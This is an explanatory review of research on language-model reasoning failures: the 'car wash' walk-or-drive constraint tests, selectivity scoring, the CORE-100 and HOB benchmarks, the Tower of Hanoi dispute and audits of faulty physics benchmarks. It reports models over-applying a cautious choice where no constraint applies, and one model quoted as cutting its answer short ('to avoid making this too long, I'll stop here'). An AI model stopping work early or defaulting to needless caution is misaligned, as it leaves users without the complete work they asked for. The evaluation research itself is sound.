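The distance can't affect the right answer, so varying it is an invariance test. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) reasons from the goal. Washing the car requires the car to be at the car wash, and it is currently with its owner, so any workable plan has to move the car, whatever the distance.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues tried 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, on seven open models. They made each model answer at once, without writing any reasoning, and computed

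s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For comparison, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the coffee shop is near and drive if it is far.

In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance, much as it did for coffee. The car wash curve was lower. If the need to bring the car determined the choice, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance, and Li and colleagues expected it to stay roughly constant.

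| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for the car wash at 10 m | Average shift over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
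| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, so it would have passed the original question. But it barely preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it prefer driving. Qwen3-4B's score shifted four times as far, but it had favoured walking so strongly to begin with that it still preferred walking by a wide margin. Scores aren't strictly comparable between models, because some models give more extreme probabilities than others. Still, someone who asked only the original question would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B noticed the constraint and Qwen3-4B ignored it, although the constraint clearly affected both.

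A model this close to the boundary can also change its answer when the format changes. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for a written reason as well, GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten tries.

Li and colleagues also report that the two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model, both for the car wash and for similar questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be strongly correlated, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Better evidence is that six models switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, even though the car is needed just as much at 10 metres.

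GPT-OSS-120B never switched, so its case is less clear. A model could work out that the car has to come along and still give "walk" a little more probability when the distance is short, just as a floor area lowered the probability of a correct kinetic energy. The sweep shows how the answer depends on the prompt, but it can't show how the model computes the answer or what these models would answer after reasoning in writing.

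The same pattern can occur even when models answer well. Another sweep varied the price at a cheaper business that didn't offer the service the customer needed. Five of six models avoided that business at every price, although their preference still shifted with the price.

### What a correct "drive" is worth

If someone wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home, and walking is the sensible choice. A model that answers "drive" only as a cautious default would fail a test that pairs this question with the original.

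Li and colleagues score such pairs by *selectivity*,

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model makes the constrained choice (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it makes that choice when the constraint has been removed. S is 1 for a model that always switches correctly. It is 0 for a model that always drives, always walks or tosses a coin.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the constrained choice every time the constraint applied (p_A = 1.00) and 18 percent of the time when it didn't (p_R = 0.18), so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Li and colleagues call p_R *over-activation*. The opposite error, *under-activation*, is 1 − p_A, the rate at which a model misses a constraint that applies.

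A test that asks only the original kind of question reports p_A. The average accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, and the difference between the two is

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ (over-activation − under-activation).

The ordinary score is therefore too high for any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ordinary score is 1.00 instead of 0.91.

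### One hundred matched pairs

To see how common the problem was, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and tested 14 models on it. Its misleading cues include nearness, low cost and speed. Its hidden constraints include presence (the object has to be there), capability (a sofa is too heavy to carry) and scope (a petrol station may not repair tyres). On 19 scenarios, each written with three strengths of cue, average accuracy rose from 70 percent with the strongest cue to 84 percent with the weakest.

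But HOB could not measure selectivity well, because the versions without the constraint also differed from the originals in other ways, by ten words on average. When the researchers checked 100 of these pairs, only four met the standard they later set for a minimal change.

They then built CORE-100, which has 100 scenarios in closely matched versions. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of them preferred the same action and two auditors agreed that nothing else had changed. Each of ten models chose between two labelled options, seven times per version.

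| Model | Constrained choice when the constraint applies | Constrained choice when it doesn't | Selectivity | Constrained choice when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
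| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

Every model over-applied constraints more often than it missed them, so the ordinary score overstated all ten models' performance. Paired scoring also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The order of the top five is uncertain because their uncertainty ranges overlap, but the gap between them and GPT-5.4 or Llama 4 Scout is much too large to be chance.

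Nine models scored below the human raters, but the comparison favours the raters because the scenarios in the test were selected using their own judgements. This selection removed most of the questions that people would have disagreed about. Even so, the human score falls within the uncertainty ranges of the top four models.

Selectivity also gives the two errors equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. Walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, which is worse than wasting a little fuel by driving 50 metres to buy a gift card. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that recommends driving too often over one that recommends it too rarely.

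Models with similar scores can fail in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 usually switched its answer correctly in 81 scenarios and made the constrained choice in both versions of the other 19. It never made the unconstrained choice in both versions. GPT-OSS-120B had the same 19 cases of excess caution, but also 14 in which it usually missed the constraint.

### When the object has to be there

Models missed constraints most often in scenarios like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. On average, the ten models got the constrained choice right 73 percent of the time in these scenarios, compared with 92 to almost 100 percent for the other kinds of constraint. One question asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

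Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the car wash scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very few, while GPT-5.4 was wrong more than half the time. These results are more mixed than Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. There are only 16 scenarios, and the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, but a difference as large as the one between accuracies of 0.47 and 1.00 is hard to attribute to chance.

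The failing models do seem able to draw the right conclusion from the constraint once it is stated. When the researchers added a clause stating it, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout made the right choice 16 percentage points more often than with an irrelevant clause of similar length, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 12 points more often. The irrelevant clause by itself made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information rather than the extra words.

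### Prompts that seemed to help

If models can use a constraint once someone states it, a prompt that makes them look for constraints should help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, task, action and result before giving advice. This raised its score on the car wash question from 0 to 17 out of 20. Giving it facts about the user instead, including where the car was parked, raised the score only to 6.

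Jo didn't ask about a gift card, so the prompt might only have made the model favour driving. There is some evidence that it did more, since the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. But this evidence comes from one question and one model.

Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on both versions of their scenarios. One asked the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. Across four models, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity with the prompt to break down the goal.

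A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 made the constrained choice 31 percentage points more often when no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its score on the ordinary questions hardly changed, so a test without the paired versions would have missed this decline.

On HOB, listing the conditions raised the overall share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly on all ten tries from 51 to 58 percent. The whole gain came from prompts without the constraint. On prompts with the constraint, where listing the conditions was supposed to help, the share fell from 67 to 57 percent.

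GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret. The same prompt raised its HOB score from 66 to 75 percent, and the gain was about equally large with and without the constraint, so greater caution in general can't explain it. But the prompt lowered the model's selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. The prompt may have made GPT-5.4 more consistent, which would raise its HOB score because HOB requires ten right answers out of ten.

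The format of CORE-100 may also have made the prompts less effective. Each response had to give the answer on its first line, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand had to choose before it could list anything. Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), suggests that this order matters. With the structured prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 tries. With that prompt inside a product's much longer one, which also told the model to lead with specifics, the score fell to between 0 and 30 percent. In one response, the model recommended walking and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

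This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers and the prompts didn't help it either. But the CORE-100 result is better evidence about these prompts on forced-choice questions than about prompting in general, because people who ask for advice usually get several paragraphs rather than a single letter.

### A grader that enforced a missing constraint

Researchers often use a language model to grade free-form answers and tell it what each question is meant to test, which can cause grading errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses for which they already knew the answering model's choice. When the grader was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded every response correctly. When it was also given a description of the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions without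 that constraint.

The description was false for those versions, so the grader's errors were partly due to incorrect instructions. HOB's own grader was told when a constraint was absent, and its errors were less extreme. Human graders still agreed with it less often on questions where the constraint was absent (75 to 87 percent of the time) than on the others (89 to 97 percent).

This kind of error may have affected an earlier study by three of the same researchers, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). That study tested the same four kinds of prompt on scenarios drawn from HOB, with a single language model as the grader. On average, each prompt seemed to lower accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points when the constraint was absent. On CORE-100, where a simple program read off the chosen letter, over-activation rose by at most 7 points, apart from one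 large rise in DeepSeek R1. The 40-point drop is hard to believe without checking it, though the grader may not account for all of the difference, because the questions and most of the models were also different.

### Does the model notice the constraint?

The same earlier study also applied linear probes to the activations of two open models. The probes detected whether a prompt contained the constraint with 94.5 percent accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, but their outputs were only weakly related to which answer the model preferred. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models represent the constraint but often fail to use it.

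The probe scores alone don't establish that. If the two versions of a scenario also differed in length or wording, as most of HOB's did, the probes could have picked up on those differences instead.

Their causal intervention is more informative. They took the activations at the end of a prompt that stated the constraint and copied them into a run where it was only implied. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong answers by 6.4 in favour of the right one. When the constraint was absent, the same edit changed the difference by only 0.8, so it didn't simply make the model more cautious in general. In GPT-OSS-20B, the edit had almost no effect, but the researchers changed only one layer at one position, so that model may use the information elsewhere.

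### Larger collections without a control

Other researchers have collected many questions of this kind, but without matching versions that remove the constraint. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The five questions of this type tied for the hardest category, with eight models averaging 40 percent. A model that always chose to bring the vehicle would presumably have done very well on them.

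Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as a plan that depends on carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests also contain numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to do the task 54.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 percent of the time. We can't infer much about ordinary use from these rates, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests and selected the ones that a strong model failed.

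Models often mentioned that the task was impossible and then attempted it anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the physical fact alone, without the task. The models answered more than 90 percent of these questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised scores considerably. But every task in their collection is impossible, so a model that rejected every task would get a perfect score. Until someone tests the same instruction on feasible tasks, such as carrying water in a jug, we can't tell whether it helps models recognize impossible tasks or just makes them reject more tasks.

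### Newer models and a famous question

Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 results in July 2026, and no published test of the car wash question seems to cover models released since then. Reasoning may help newer models. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. The blogger chorrocks describes an exception in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, in which DeepSeek R1 worked out the right answer, then started treating the question as a riddle and recommended walking.

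Asking a new model the original question no longer tells us much. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says in the same article that models have already learned it from online discussions. The gift card version is a quick check, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would probably recommend driving there too.

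## When failure comes from the test

A faulty test can make a model seem to rely on a shortcut when it doesn't. In the car wash study, a misleading description led the grader to mark right answers wrong. Other tests have included problems with no solution, required answers too long to write out, or graded good answers against an incorrect answer key. The best-known dispute of this kind began with Apple's study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

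### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules, so they used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks must be moved from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap ends by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld. They made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, pairs or blocks, and a simulator checked every move.

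"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles of different sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

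Two further results suggested that the models had no general method. Near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were far from their limit of 64,000 tokens. When the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping included a solution algorithm, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

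### How long the answer has to be

To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write.

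| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could write out the solution for 13 disks within the 64,000-token limit. The original experiments included puzzles that large, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those with more than 12 disks.

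But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Stopping early could explain unfinished answers, and perhaps the shorter reasoning, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

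Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the failures came from the length of the answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often repeating the same cycles of legal moves. So this part of the original finding held up in a different model, even without a long answer to write.

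### River crossings with no solution

The River Crossing result held up less well. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original experiments included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases and pointed out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

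When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger problem is easier because it can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. Everyone stays with their own agent, and each round trip moves one more pair across, for 197 crossings in total. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the smaller problem needs a less obvious plan. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Solving 100 pairs is evidence that the model can repeat a routine, but it isn't evidence that the model can find any plan of that length.

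### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models had evidently learned the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without being able to follow it. The objection is fair, but it also means that the long move lists tested something other than whether the models had learned how to solve the puzzle.

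*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed the planning. It gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer directly, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model can therefore fail a long task that requires no planning.

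If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps that a model completes with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, the figure is about 693 steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. A model with a 90 percent chance at one size would have chances of about 81, 66, 43, 19 and 3 percent at the next five. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse in accuracy as disks are added, even from a correct method with rare slips.

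A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the data, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95 percent accuracy, the same error rate per move would give it a 66 percent chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks, but its accuracy had collapsed by then. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

One possible reason for the collapse is that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. But this didn't happen to Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, so the effect may not explain the collapse of reasoning models.

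Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out slips by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But this method removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, so if the most probable token at some step is wrong, the model will make that mistake every time.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports mistakes of this kind in Checker Jumping. The researchers explained the winning strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting board. Most moves were almost always right, but on large boards a few were wrong more than half the time. In the hardest cases they examined, o4-mini typically left one checker out of a long run of red ones, and GPT-5.2 added one too many to a run of blue ones. These are copying errors, and numbering the checkers might prevent many of them. But copying errors don't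 explain every failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk already has its own number, o4-mini made few errors per move, and most of those came from choosing the wrong move.

With the algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied for Checker Jumping, the model still had to search for the solution by trying every possible move and going back after a dead end. Their Tower of Hanoi algorithm determined every move, so the lack of improvement there is better evidence of trouble with execution.

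### Newer models on the same kinds of puzzle

The length of task that models can execute has grown quickly. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a version of the running-total task in which they received all the words at once and could reason first, and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 look several moves ahead and vote whenever its answers disagreed. With this help, it solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80 percent of attempts.

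Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles of increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of all tasks and Gemini 3 Pro just over 70 percent, but both still failed at the highest levels of several puzzles. They argue that performance should decline gradually under genuine algorithmic reasoning, and they take the abrupt failures as a sign of brittle heuristics. But they also give the formula for independent errors, which predicts that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi will fall steeply even with a correct method.

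Some of their results may also come from the answer format. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, including Gemini 3 Pro, despite its high overall score. The answer had to be a string of 81 digits, which is easy to get wrong by one digit. Length alone doesn't put a plan out of reach, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has solved Blocksworld tasks that need more than 1,000 steps. The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Models still fail when a puzzle is large enough, but the size at which they fail keeps growing, and failure alone doesn't show that they rely on a shortcut.

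### Physics questions with the wrong answers

A puzzle simulator can at least check which moves are legal, but physics benchmarks depend on people to write clear questions and correct answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six of these benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by academic experts. CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt covers research-level problems from many fields. The other three use existing exercises and exam questions.

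For four benchmarks, reviewers examined only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They judged whether each failure came from the question or its official answer, the grading, or the model, and the researchers then excluded the faulty questions. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists checked every question in the audit, whether or not the model had failed it, and repaired faulty ones where they could.

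| Benchmark | Faulty question or answer | Faulty grading | Model wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

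Some of the faults are easy to see. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same value in the form √6P/18. One question asked how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gave neither its speed nor the distance. In HLE-Physics, the official value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) was −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The correct value is 2 − √2. A question in CritPt left out a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four.

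GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose to 78.7 percent after the audit, but the removal of questions could account for the whole increase. Before the audit, its score was equivalent to about 96 right answers out of 202. Removing 86 questions on which it scored zero would raise this to 96 out of 116, or about 82 percent, without any new right answers. Removing those questions was justified if they were faulty. But nobody checked the questions the model had passed, and some of those may be faulty too, so the corrected score may be too high. The reviewers also saw the model's response and an AI-generated review. When two people reviewed the same question, they agreed only 71 percent of the time, and a third review settled the disagreements.

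The other expert-written benchmarks provide stronger evidence. Specialists examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, repaired 29 and removed one, so dropping failed questions explains very little of the rise from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. For CritPt, whose official answers are secret, specialists worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on these even before repairs. If it had failed all of the other 14, its overall score would still have been 66 percent, twice the published figure. The specialists could use AI tools, which might make the same mistakes as the model. However, Ansari and colleagues cite a separate set of expert corrections obtained by Anthropic, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 percent.

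### What the corrected scores leave open

The corrected scores show that GPT-5.6 Sol can solve most well-defined physics problems of these kinds, so the low published scores were poor evidence of a shortcut. The corrected scores don't show how the model solves the problems. Three of the benchmarks use published material that may be in the training data, and on the other three the model had access to tools. None of the six systematically changes an irrelevant detail, pairs a question with a nearly identical one, or replaces a physical law. The scores also don't measure research ability. Ansari and colleagues set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

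The remaining errors are better evidence of how the model solves problems. On 45 of the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in at most one of four attempts. In one of these questions, a projectile explodes in flight, and in all four attempts the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they landed. That works if the fragments land at the same time, but here they could land at different times. In another question, the model correctly found the symmetry factors of three diagrams, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model added their reciprocals in all four attempts. Physicists normally weight such diagrams by the reciprocals, so the model may have answered the more familiar question.

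These errors look like shortcuts. A paired test could check this for the projectile problem by using one version in which the fragments land together and one in which they don't.

### Checks to make before blaming a shortcut

1. The problem must have a solution. Six pairs and a boat can be on the two banks in only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, so a computer can quickly search them all. For a written question, an expert who hasn't seen the official answer should be able to reach it from the question alone.

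2. The model must have enough room to answer. Researchers can calculate the length of a correct answer in advance and leave space for reasoning as well. They should also count answers that stop early separately from answers with a wrong move.

3. The answer key and the grading must be right. Experts should check a random sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong, and solve each problem before they see the model's response.

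4. The model should do better on a control task that is equally hard but doesn't trigger the suspected shortcut. For a planning puzzle, researchers could supply the full list of moves and ask for the board after each one. If the model fails just as often, its planning may not be at fault. People can also serve as a control, but a single attempt may not be enough to separate carelessness from a consistent mistake. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave 70 people a second try at everyday questions they had missed, they often made the same errors again.

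5. The errors should be the ones that the shortcut predicts. The Tower of Hanoi prompt in *The Illusion of Thinking* includes a solved example with three disks, which begins by moving the smallest disk to the target peg. That is the right first move for any odd number of disks, but for an even number the smallest disk has to go to the spare peg. A model that copied the opening and then played correctly would therefore succeed with seven or nine disks. With eight or ten, it would make only legal moves but build the tower on the wrong peg. Illegal moves at odd and even sizes alike would not fit this shortcut.
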